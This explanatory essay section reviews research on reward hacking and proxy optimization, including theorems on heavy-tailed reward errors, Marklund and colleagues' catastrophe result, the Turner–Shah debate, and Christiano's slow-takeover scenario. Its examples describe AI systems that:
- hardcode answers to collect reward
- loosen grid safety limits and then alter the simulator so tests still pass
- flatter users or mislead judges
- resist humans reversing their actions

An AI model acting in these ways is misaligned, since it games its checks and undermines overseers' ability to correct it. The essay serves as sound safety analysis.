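The theorem also doesn't show that training would find this policy. A run that sampled a billion outputs would have about a 0.1% chance of producing at least one with an error above a million. Kwa and colleagues point out that many other kinds of policy also score highly, and that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. With an ordinary penalty, they think reward and KL divergence would more likely both keep growing, which might allow true value to grow too. They are more worried about developers who hold KL divergence fixed, because a policy's score could then rise most easily if its ordinary answers got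 worse and its rare exploits became more extreme.

Another of their theorems assumes neither a maximizer nor training. It covers a system that picks at random among all outputs whose proxy score is above a threshold. If the error is heavy-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, a high enough threshold brings the average true value back to about what it was without selection. For example, with the same 1/t² errors and true values on a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the average true value of the selected outputs is about 0.8 at a threshold of 3, about 0.2 at 10, and about 0.02 at 100.

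To check how heavy the tails of real errors are, Kwa and colleagues used two open reward models, built on networks with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to score 30,000 random strings of tokens and 16,000 strings written by a chatbot. The scores looked light-tailed, although one set of random strings gave an ambiguous result. They also searched for strings that the larger model would overrate. A policy that used the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would be about 13 nats from the chatbot, and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03.

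Light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed too, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings. Today's most common rewards for code are simpler because they have a maximum. In the date task, a program can earn at most 1, so no output can have an error of a million and this theorem can't apply.

Even with light-tailed errors, true value can fall if the errors depend on it, and this dependence probably explains the results of Gao and colleagues. Kwa and colleagues give an example where true value is normally distributed and the proxy has normally distributed errors, but only for outputs of middling value. The highest scores then come from middling outputs with large positive errors, so selecting only the highest scores is no better than picking at random.

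### Errors that matter without being maximized

An existence theorem can show that some bad policy scores well on the proxy, but policy-gradient training can only strengthen what the current policy already does. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this kind of training and classifies reward errors by their effect on it. The analysis assumes a single prompt, rewards between −1 and 1, a simple policy with one set of features for each output, and updates computed without sampling noise.

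Some errors in the proxy have little effect on training. If the proxy overrates a bad output but still scores it below the policy's average, training will usually make that output less likely anyway. An error on an output that the policy almost never produces also has little effect at first. Shang and colleagues prove that training on the flawed proxy stays close to training on the true reward up to a time T, provided that the affected outputs start out rare enough. The starting probability their proof allows shrinks exponentially as T grows. With plausible settings for the other quantities, it is about 1 in 2 million for a run of length 1, but only about 1 in 50 billion for a run twice as long. Longer training may therefore lead the policy to exploit errors that would have had little effect in a shorter run.

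Other errors matter even though the proxy doesn't rate the bad output highest. Suppose a reward model in the date task gives proper functions 1, hardcoded ones 0.8 and failing ones 0. On a hard version of the task, the policy writes a proper function 0.1% of the time and a hardcoded one 2% of the time, so its average reward is 0.017. Training reinforces each kind of answer in proportion to its probability times its margin over the average reward. Hardcoded functions therefore get about 16 times as much reinforcement as proper ones, and they take over. By then the average reward is near 0.8, proper functions are still rare, and progress nearly stops.

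A proxy maximizer would do no harm here, because it would write proper functions and receive the full reward of 1. The useless code comes from a policy that training has only partly optimized. Shang and colleagues prove that this kind of delay can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start. Some errors therefore help, because if the proxy underrates a mediocre output, training can go straight to the best one.

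To test this idea, researchers trained a language model with 1.7 billion parameters to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier for the model at the start, giving half the reward for following just one could lead it to learn only the easy one, while a reward that required both could teach both. The pattern had exceptions, and the theory's predictions are still rough. When the researchers used the theory to improve a standard score for judging reward models, the new score's correlation with the actual gain from training stayed below 0.4.

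Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, give a guarantee that doesn't depend on how the policy came about. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward on the behavior of a reference policy, and G the new policy's gain in proxy reward over the reference. Measuring rewards in standard deviations, they prove that

$$\text{gain in true reward} \;\ge\; r\,G - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - G^2}$$

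The χ² divergence also measures how far the new policy has moved, but it increases much faster than KL divergence when a policy makes rare actions common. With r = 0.8 and a proxy gain of G = 1, the formula guarantees a true gain of at least 0.2 if χ² is 2. If χ² is 5 for the same proxy gain, there may be a true loss of up to 0.4. The bound holds for any policy that takes only actions the reference policy sometimes takes, whether it aims at the proxy, at something else or at nothing.

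### A theorem about catastrophe

The recent result with the strongest conclusion also depends most heavily on assuming a maximizer. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that almost any fixed "consequentialist" objective, meaning one that scores outcomes, leads to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough. Objectives that score the actions themselves, for example by how well an AI imitates a person, are not consequentialist in this sense.

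In their model, a designer has preferences over outcomes but can't write them down in full. The designer supplies a limited number of bits of information about these preferences, for instance by choosing between pairs of outcomes, and the agent's proxy is built from this information. The proxy is fixed before the agent learns how its environment works. The agent then learns the environment perfectly and carries out

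$$\hat\pi \in \arg\max_{\pi}\; \sum_{o} \rho^*(o \mid \pi)\,\hat r(o)$$

where ρ*(o | π) is the real probability that policy π leads to outcome o, and r̂(o) is the proxy reward for that outcome. This is a proxy maximizer in the strictest sense, since it has the highest expected proxy reward of all possible policies.

Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold set between two values, the "primordial value" and the "contemporary value". The contemporary value is the best average result from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's preferences. They think of it as roughly the situation before anyone deploys an AI. The primordial value is the best average result from an agent that knows the environment perfectly but maximizes a reward function chosen without either kind of information.

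They illustrate the gap with a humanoid robot. Controlled by an untrained network, the robot falls over and lies there. A superintelligent robot that maximized an arbitrary function of its camera images might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. Similarly, a coding agent that acted at random on the software of an electricity grid would struggle to get a single change accepted. A highly capable agent, rewarded for fewer outages and for passing simulated tests, might loosen the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns and then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass.

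The main theorem gives the minimum information that a safe proxy must contain about the true reward:

$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p_{att}}\; D_{KL}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(b)\big)$$

V† is the safety threshold, b is slightly above the primordial value, and Bern(v) is a coin that lands heads with probability v. An outcome's attainability is the chance that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, and p_att is the highest attainability of any single outcome.

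The simplest case shows where the formula comes from. Suppose one outcome in 1,000 is safe, and all outcomes are sorted into a billion equally sized groups, only one of which is attainable. The agent will find out which group that is and pick the outcome in it with the highest proxy score. The designer doesn't know the group in advance, so to get a safe result half the time, a safe outcome must have the highest proxy score in about half of the groups. This takes about 4 bits of information per group, or 4 billion bits in total. A choice between two outcomes supplies at most one bit, so the designer would have to make at least 4 billion choices.

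Whether this is prohibitive depends on how much information the proxy needs and how much is available. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one safe outcome for a coding agent could take terabytes, and that the proxy would have to cover millions or billions of such outcomes. But their theorem assumes that learning about one outcome reveals nothing about any other, which is far from true of human preferences. They also prove a version where outcomes form groups with identical rewards, and argue that the requirement stays large if similar outcomes are about equally attainable. A reward model built on a pretrained network can also draw on far more than 4 billion bits of human writing, although only part of that concerns what people want.

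The safety of simple or random behavior is mostly an assumption. The theorem matters only where a policy chosen in ignorance does much better than pursuing an arbitrary goal. The robot and electricity grid examples make this plausible, but it isn't proved mathematically.

Marklund and colleagues then limit the agent's capability by replacing the exact maximizer with the exponential reweighting that describes ideal RLHF, starting from the best policies a designer could choose in ignorance. Their result, which they call "Goldilocks' Law", is that however few bits the designer supplies, some proxy with some moderate amount of optimization does better than the contemporary value, as long as some of the starting policies are better than others.

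For instance, suppose two policies look equally good beforehand but have true values of 0.6 and 0.4. If a proxy scores the better policy one point higher, mild optimization raises that policy's probability from 50% to 73% and the average value from 0.50 to 0.55. The theorem shows only that a suitable proxy and optimization strength exist, not how to find them, and the proxy a company already has might not work.

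### Can a capable policy stand in for a maximizer?

The paper's abstract states that its results apply to any objective that current industrial pipelines produce. The results may cover all those objectives, but the theorem assumes an agent that maximizes them. The paper's conclusion acknowledges that companies usually stop training early and deploy systems with fixed parameters, which don't explicitly optimize an objective while running. It leaves to future work the question of when such systems are safe.

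Marklund and colleagues treat the maximizer as a very capable agent because it knows its environment. But the maximizer also ranks everything it could do by proxy reward. A coding agent might understand the grid's simulator well enough to alter it and still have no tendency to do so. A set of habits can earn the highest possible reward in training without being the theorem's maximizer, which has to find the best policy in any environment it is placed in.

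A trained policy also has information about human preferences that the theorem leaves out. The theorem assumes that the agent gets all such information through the proxy, so a proxy with few bits gives it almost none. A language model learns a great deal about ordinary human conduct in pretraining, and keeps much of it when training on a reward changes only part of its behavior.

However, the danger doesn't require an exact maximizer. Suppose that, in the simplest case above, the proxy contains almost no information about safety. An agent that picked at random from the million attainable outcomes with the highest proxy scores would get a safe one only about once in 1,000 attempts, just like the maximizer. The danger arises because the agent can bring about almost any attainable outcome and uses the proxy to choose among them. The same reasoning could apply to a capable policy that did this,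 but not to one that mostly stayed within familiar behavior, even if training had made its bad behavior more common.

The definition of catastrophe had a similar problem, because one of its reference points was the performance of a maximizer. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) replaced the definition in November, in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. They explain that the earlier version relied on non-obvious facts about what an agent with an unrelated goal would achieve.

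The new definition compares an agent with a "baseline value", the result if nobody deploys it, and an "orthogonal value", the result of a very simple course of events that has no connection with human preferences. In the video game Minecraft, where players build cities out of blocks, the baseline might be a city that its builder keeps improving. An orthogonal course of events might fill the world with random blocks, or with nothing but air. Performance V is catastrophic to degree η if

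$$V \le \eta V^{\perp} + (1-\eta)V^{\emptyset}$$

where V^⊥ is the orthogonal value and V^∅ the baseline. If the baseline is 100 and the orthogonal value is 0, an agent that averages 40 is catastrophic to degree 0.6, meaning that it undoes 60% of what people had. A robot that knocks over a vase also ends up below the baseline, but only barely.

The definition doesn't refer to what the agent wants or how well it optimizes, so it applies equally to a maximizer and to an agent with a patchwork of habits. It works poorly for judging rare disasters, because V is an average. An agent with a 95% chance of raising the value to 110 and a 5% chance of reducing it to 0 counts as an improvement, because the average is 104.5.

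The November paper also treats random behavior more carefully. An agent that isn't trying to achieve anything is safe only in environments where doing serious damage takes skill. In Minecraft, an agent that pressed buttons at random would change almost nothing, so its result would be slightly below the baseline. But in some environments random actions could transform everything, and the result could be about as bad as the orthogonal value.

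This definition lets researchers ask whether ordinary training on a flawed proxy produces a catastrophic policy, without first assuming that the policy is a maximizer. The paper doesn't answer that question. To answer it, researchers would have to describe which policies training reaches, as Shang and colleagues do for a single prompt, and what those policies do outside their training environments.

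## Does the risk argument survive if no system searches for flaws in its proxy?

The catastrophe theorem applies to an agent that ranks everything it could do by its proxy reward. In three 2022 essays, Turner argued that developers don't need to build such an agent, and that many standard arguments for AI risk fail without one. Critics in the comments, chiefly the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, replied that the same danger arises in another form.

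### An agent that wants high marks

Turner's main illustration is a mother whose son neglects his schoolwork. Suppose she could make him care either about working hard or about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work.

At first, he would study either way. But a boy who cares about her judgment will learn more about it as he gets smarter. He may notice that she has a crush on his gym teacher and overrates any plan that involves being near the gym, so he spends more time there. If he became vastly intelligent, he might find that scribbling certain symbols on a blackboard with his head at a certain angle would make her rate his day at 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9, and he would do it because he only wants a high rating.

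Turner calls an agent like this a grader-optimizer, meaning that its main aim is a high score from some grader. A grader-optimizer is a proxy maximizer. It doesn't have to tamper with anything, and the grader can even be a calculation inside the agent. Turner distinguishes this from using a grader in training, which only applies training pressure and may produce an agent that doesn't care about grades.

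Choosing a simpler goal wouldn't help. Turner expects that a superintelligent agent searching a large space of real-world plans would find one that fools its grader, even if the grader only checks whether the agent has planted flowers or won at tic-tac-toe. He concludes that the problem comes from aiming an agent at evaluations, not from the complexity of human values.

### Values that steer the search

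The last of the three essays, *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading* (Turner, 2022), describes an alternative. Turner uses "value" to mean something inside an agent that influences its decisions in certain situations. A person who values candy might have thousands of such small influences. One makes them reach for candy when they see it, another makes getting candy a subgoal when they are hungry and their plans allow it, and a third makes them salivate when they hear the word.

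If the person lost the last of these, or had to be a little hungrier before the second took effect, they would still value candy and still get it. Turner doubts that any part of the brain gives every possible future a candy score. Someone who searched for whatever most stimulated the candy-related neurons would probably find something very unlike candy, but a person who likes candy has no reason to run that search.

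Turner applies the same idea to an agent that plans. Suppose an agent wants diamonds, and its estimates of how many diamonds a plan will yield can be badly wrong for strange plans. It could work on better ways to synthesize diamonds, or it could explore plans that involve simulating hostile superintelligences, one of which might trick it into expecting an enormous number of diamonds. The agent can foresee this before exploring, and because being tricked produces no diamonds, it works on synthesis instead. It would seek out the trick only if it wanted a high estimate rather than diamonds.

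The same difference appears in the example of the rare pure-sugar fruit. A shopper who wants sugar should sample as many fruits as possible to find one. A shopper who wants nutrients and knows about the pure-sugar fruit also judges by sweetness, but treats it as a fallible guide and stops at a few hundred to limit the chance of picking a bad one.

This works only if the shopper knows about the bad fruit. Someone who believed that sugar was a nutrient would see no reason to stop. Turner's argument likewise covers only errors that the agent would recognize by its own standards, not differences between those standards and ours.

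### What are the agent's actions selected for?

Shah agreed that an agent motivated to get high evaluations might trick its evaluator, but he objected to the conclusion that developers should prefer agents with values. He argued that a capable agent's actions are very strongly selected from all the things it could do, however the agent works inside. He concluded that we need a reason to think they are selected for good outcomes and not for something slightly different.

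In the school example, Shah asked how the mother would give her son exactly the value she intended. She might instead give him a love of difficult tasks. He would then take harder and harder courses and get worse and worse grades, without trying to fool anyone.

The same could happen with diamonds. A trainer might mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones and reward the agent for making them, which would strengthen its interest in pictures. Or the agent might often think about pretty, transparent rocks just before it makes diamonds, so that the reward strengthens its interest in them. If that agent later became powerful enough, it might fill the universe with clear quartz, because its values would steer its search, as Turner describes, but toward transparent rocks instead of diamonds.

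In this version of the Goodhart argument, the flawed proxy causes harm by shaping the agent's values during training. The agent may never think about the proxy, and switching the grader off after training would not make the agent any safer.

Turner replied that his critics were relying on vague arguments about selection that prove too much, and he asked them to explain the mechanism. Values can differ without leading to disaster. Of two people obsessed with diamonds, one might prefer pink and the other white, but both would make diamonds even if they became superintelligent. Turner also imagines having a value that controls all his decisions whenever he sees one particular QR code and is otherwise inactive. His life would probably turn out much the same. On this view, a critic who says that a value is slightly wrong must also say in which situations it is wrong and what the agent then does.

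Shah asked Turner to name something that the argument wrongly proves, and said he had never claimed that values must be perfect. He was worried about errors like the quartz one, where the agent mainly wants the wrong thing. Evolution shows that selecting for an outcome needn't produce a creature that wants it. This is consistent with Shah's argument, which requires only that training could leave a capable agent wanting something we didn't intend.

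Turner's case defeats one common form of the Goodhart argument, which holds that a capable agent will find and exploit any flaw in its values. A flaw in a rarely used part of a value may never matter, because the agent isn't looking for it, but a flaw in what the agent pursues every day is still dangerous.

### Are values easier to get right than graders?

Shah suspected that teaching an agent a value and building a good grader are the same problem. To teach a value, developers must judge the agent's behavior accurately during training, because each misjudgment strengthens something they didn't want. If they could judge behavior that accurately, they would also have a good grader. He called this argument very loose, and conceded that getting 80% of the way to accurate judgment might be enough to instill a value, while a grader might need to be more than 99% of the way there if an agent is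 searching for its flaws.

This concession matters because Turner claims a similar gap. During training, the grader has to judge only what a partly trained agent happens to try, whereas a grader-optimizer's grader has to withstand the best attack that the finished agent can devise.

Shah also doubted that an agent's own values would hold up as it pursued them. Imagine an agent that runs so many diamond factories that an efficiency gain of 0.001% is worth a lot. It thinks of a cheaper process that leaves some impurities, and has to decide how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond. Its search for efficiency keeps leading it to the weak points in its idea of a diamond, although it isn't trying to fool itself. Suppose it accepts stones 1% less pure than before, because they barely differ from stones that already count. After 50 such decisions, purity would be down to about 60%.

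Another participant in the discussion replied that an agent devoted to diamonds would foresee this. It might accept 99.9% purity only after finding a way to commit itself never to go lower. The participant guessed, with low confidence, that the agent would end up allowing roughly as much impurity as it thought normal when it first learned what diamonds were. Turner similarly argued that an agent with values may stumble on such errors but wants to avoid them, while a grader-optimizer seeks them out. Both replies depend on the agent regarding the drift as an error, but it has no original standard to protect if training never settled how pure a diamond must be.

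Grader-optimizers also proved difficult to define precisely. Turner sketched a value-driven planner in code. It starts with an empty plan, generates five possible changes at a time, adopts one that it predicts will lead to more diamonds, and repeats. Shah asked why this wasn't a grader-optimizer, since the loop's only purpose seemed to be raising the predicted number of diamonds.

Turner answered that a grader-optimizer would predict the output of its diamond grader, whereas his planner predicts the number of diamonds. He added that the two would have learned to think of different plans, because only an agent rewarded for high grades in training would be inclined to study the grader's code. Shah replied that both agents rely on a fallible prediction, so the outcome depends on how well the predictor detects attempts to fool it. Turner acknowledged that he had no satisfactory general definition.

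Without a definition, his conclusion is hard to apply to existing models. For example, the late o3 checkpoint doesn't clearly belong to either type.

### Getting what we can measure

Turner and Shah mainly discussed what happens inside a single agent. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop RLHF, described a danger that depends much less on what happens inside any one agent. The first part of *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) is about a society that gets steadily better at reaching measurable goals and loses control of everything else.

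If a system has to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, it can try many messages and send more of the ones that work. If it instead has to help Bob decide whether voting for Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants, it can't learn by trial and error in the same way, because no quick measurement shows whether he decided well. Measurable goals are already easier to pursue than goals that are hard to measure, and Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap.

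At first, people notice when a measure goes wrong, improve it, and ban the worst abuses. But companies that AI systems run for profit keep finding more ways to make money by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Eventually the economy becomes too complicated for people to correct by reasoning about it, so they hand that job to automated systems, which also learn from measured results. People really do get richer for a while, and well-informed people disagree about whether anything is wrong. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Human reasoning gradually loses influence over where society is going.

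No single system in this scenario has to aim for a high score. In the discussion under his essay, Christiano said that machine learning mostly means either trying many things and doing more of what works, or considering many things and doing the one that is predicted to work. A system that does the second could be a proxy maximizer, but the first requires only training pressure. Developers keep the versions that score best, customers buy whatever shows the best results, and competitors copy what sells or lose business. The next round of training then starts from the versions that remain. Smaldino and McElreath's honest laboratories declined in much the same way.

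### How much correction is enough?

The outcome depends heavily on how much the developers correct the model between rounds of retraining. Suppose the coding model writes hardcoded programs 2% of the time, and each round multiplies the odds of a hardcoded program by 1.5. After each round, the developers look for hardcoded programs and train against them, which lowers the odds again.

| Effect of correction after each round | Hardcoded programs after ten rounds |
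|---|---|
| None | 54% |
| Lowers the odds by a fifth | 11% |
| Lowers the odds by half | 0.1% |

The developers don't have to catch everything, because the habit in this example shrinks as long as they lower the odds by more than a third each time. If they lower them by less, it grows. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that a shrinking problem can start to grow if people get modestly worse at spotting a fault.

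Christiano's story assumes that people become less able to correct problems. In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he says the most likely risk comes from a world in which very few people understand the most important domains. Training can also weaken correction directly, as it did when Wen and colleagues' policies became better at getting human judges to accept wrong answers.

Recent experience with products is more encouraging for faults that people can see. OpenAI quickly withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update, and the low cheating rates in Gray Swan's tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models suggest that developers can reduce at least some visible cheating. But a correction can come too late for the next model, as it did when the goblin habit returned in GPT-5.5.

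### Five hundred gallons of vinegar

In *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, the forum user Grue_Slinky doubts that people would let things go so far. In the late 1940s, the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, which finds the best solution to a large class of problems. He later used it to plan his diet and told his wife to serve whatever the computer recommended. The first result included 500 gallons of vinegar. After he removed vinegar as an option, the next included 200 bouillon cubes a day. A few attempts later, he gave up and followed a common-sense diet.

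Grue_Slinky argues that people usually treat new methods this way, trying them on everything, seeing where they fail, and no longer using them there. Dantzig's program is an especially relevant example because it did maximize its objective, which was badly specified. It did no harm because Dantzig checked the menu it produced before following it.

One reader answered that Dantzig could ignore the recommended bathtub of vinegar, whereas the systems in Christiano's story act on their own and make subtler mistakes. Another commenter, replying to Christiano, thought that learning by trial and error would give people plenty of warning. In that commenter's example, a system that had to lower the crime rate might make the forms for reporting crimes longer. People would quickly notice and fix the problem, and the system would go through many such failures before it found a trick that nobody noticed.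 The commenter expected the result to be no worse than modern capitalism. This is a reason to worry less about the early failures, but a long series of fixes also selects for tricks that people don't notice.

Grue_Slinky also found no sign of the process in 2019, when machine learning was already in wide use. One reply was that the process should become serious only once AI accounts for a very large share of the economy, perhaps more than 90%. Another cited the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says social media algorithms have learned to make users more extreme because extreme users click more predictably. By one account, though, Facebook had already changed its system. The GPT-4o episode is a small but clearer case of a measured reward pulling a product away from what its makers wanted.

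Finally, Grue_Slinky asked why we should worry about measurability in particular, when deep learning has also struggled with scarce data and with working out causes. One reader expected progress to remove those other limits, and thought the ability most likely to lag behind was doing what people mean rather than what they measure. Christiano agreed that AI doesn't necessarily favor measurable goals. He was describing what he thought was most likely to go wrong, and his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

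Even people who accept the story disagree about how bad the result would be. The reader who mentioned 90% of the economy imagined that everyone alive would lead a great life, better than today's, but that humanity would lose more than 99% of the future's potential value because it no longer controlled where things were heading. The six or so people with whom this reader had discussed the story all thought that daily life would get worse too.

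### Where the two sides part

Part of the disagreement is about how hard a capable system searches. Turner pictures an agent that thinks of a few plans, improves one of them step by step, and avoids lines of thought that would probably mislead it. Shah replied that considering only two or three plans doesn't make an agent safe, because whatever produced those plans had already done most of the selecting. A heavily trained policy that writes a single program may therefore be more strongly optimized than an untrained one that picks the best of ten. Shah agreed that an agent would be meaningfully safer for a while if its plans stayed close to ones that people have already tried, but he expects that people will eventually want very novel plans.

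The two sides also disagree about how an agent would behave in situations far from those in training. One of Turner's readers imagined the hardworking boy moving to a tropical island, where school is a set of recorded lectures and his grandmother never disciplines him. Most of the small influences that kept him working are gone, so to keep working he has to recognize hard work as one of his goals and plan for it deliberately. The reader expects a sufficiently intelligent agent to do this with all its values and combine them into a single explicit goal, which it would then maximize. Goodhart's law would then apply again. Another reader answered that the decision to adopt a goal also comes from existing values, and that few people who grow up believing they shouldn't kill abandon that belief when they take up philosophy.

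An agent that can make itself more intelligent will end up far from the conditions it was trained in. Turner expects an agent that values diamonds to avoid becoming "smarter" in ways that would lead it to deceive itself, since that would leave it with fewer diamonds. Shah is less sure, and points out that if people could edit their own brains, several would probably destroy themselves through carelessness.

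The risk also depends on whether people can still undo mistakes once they find them. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano argued that changes eventually become impossible to roll back, because by then almost all the actors in the world are AI systems that don't want people to reverse them. He has also written that misaligned power-seeking is the main way the failures in his story would become permanent.

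This limits what the story can show if AI systems have no goals that a reversal would frustrate. Any resistance would then have to come from people, such as owners who profit from the measured results and governments afraid of falling behind. They could do great harm, but societies have sometimes overcome such resistance. AI systems that do have such goals could resist much more effectively, and their goals could be unrelated to the proxy.
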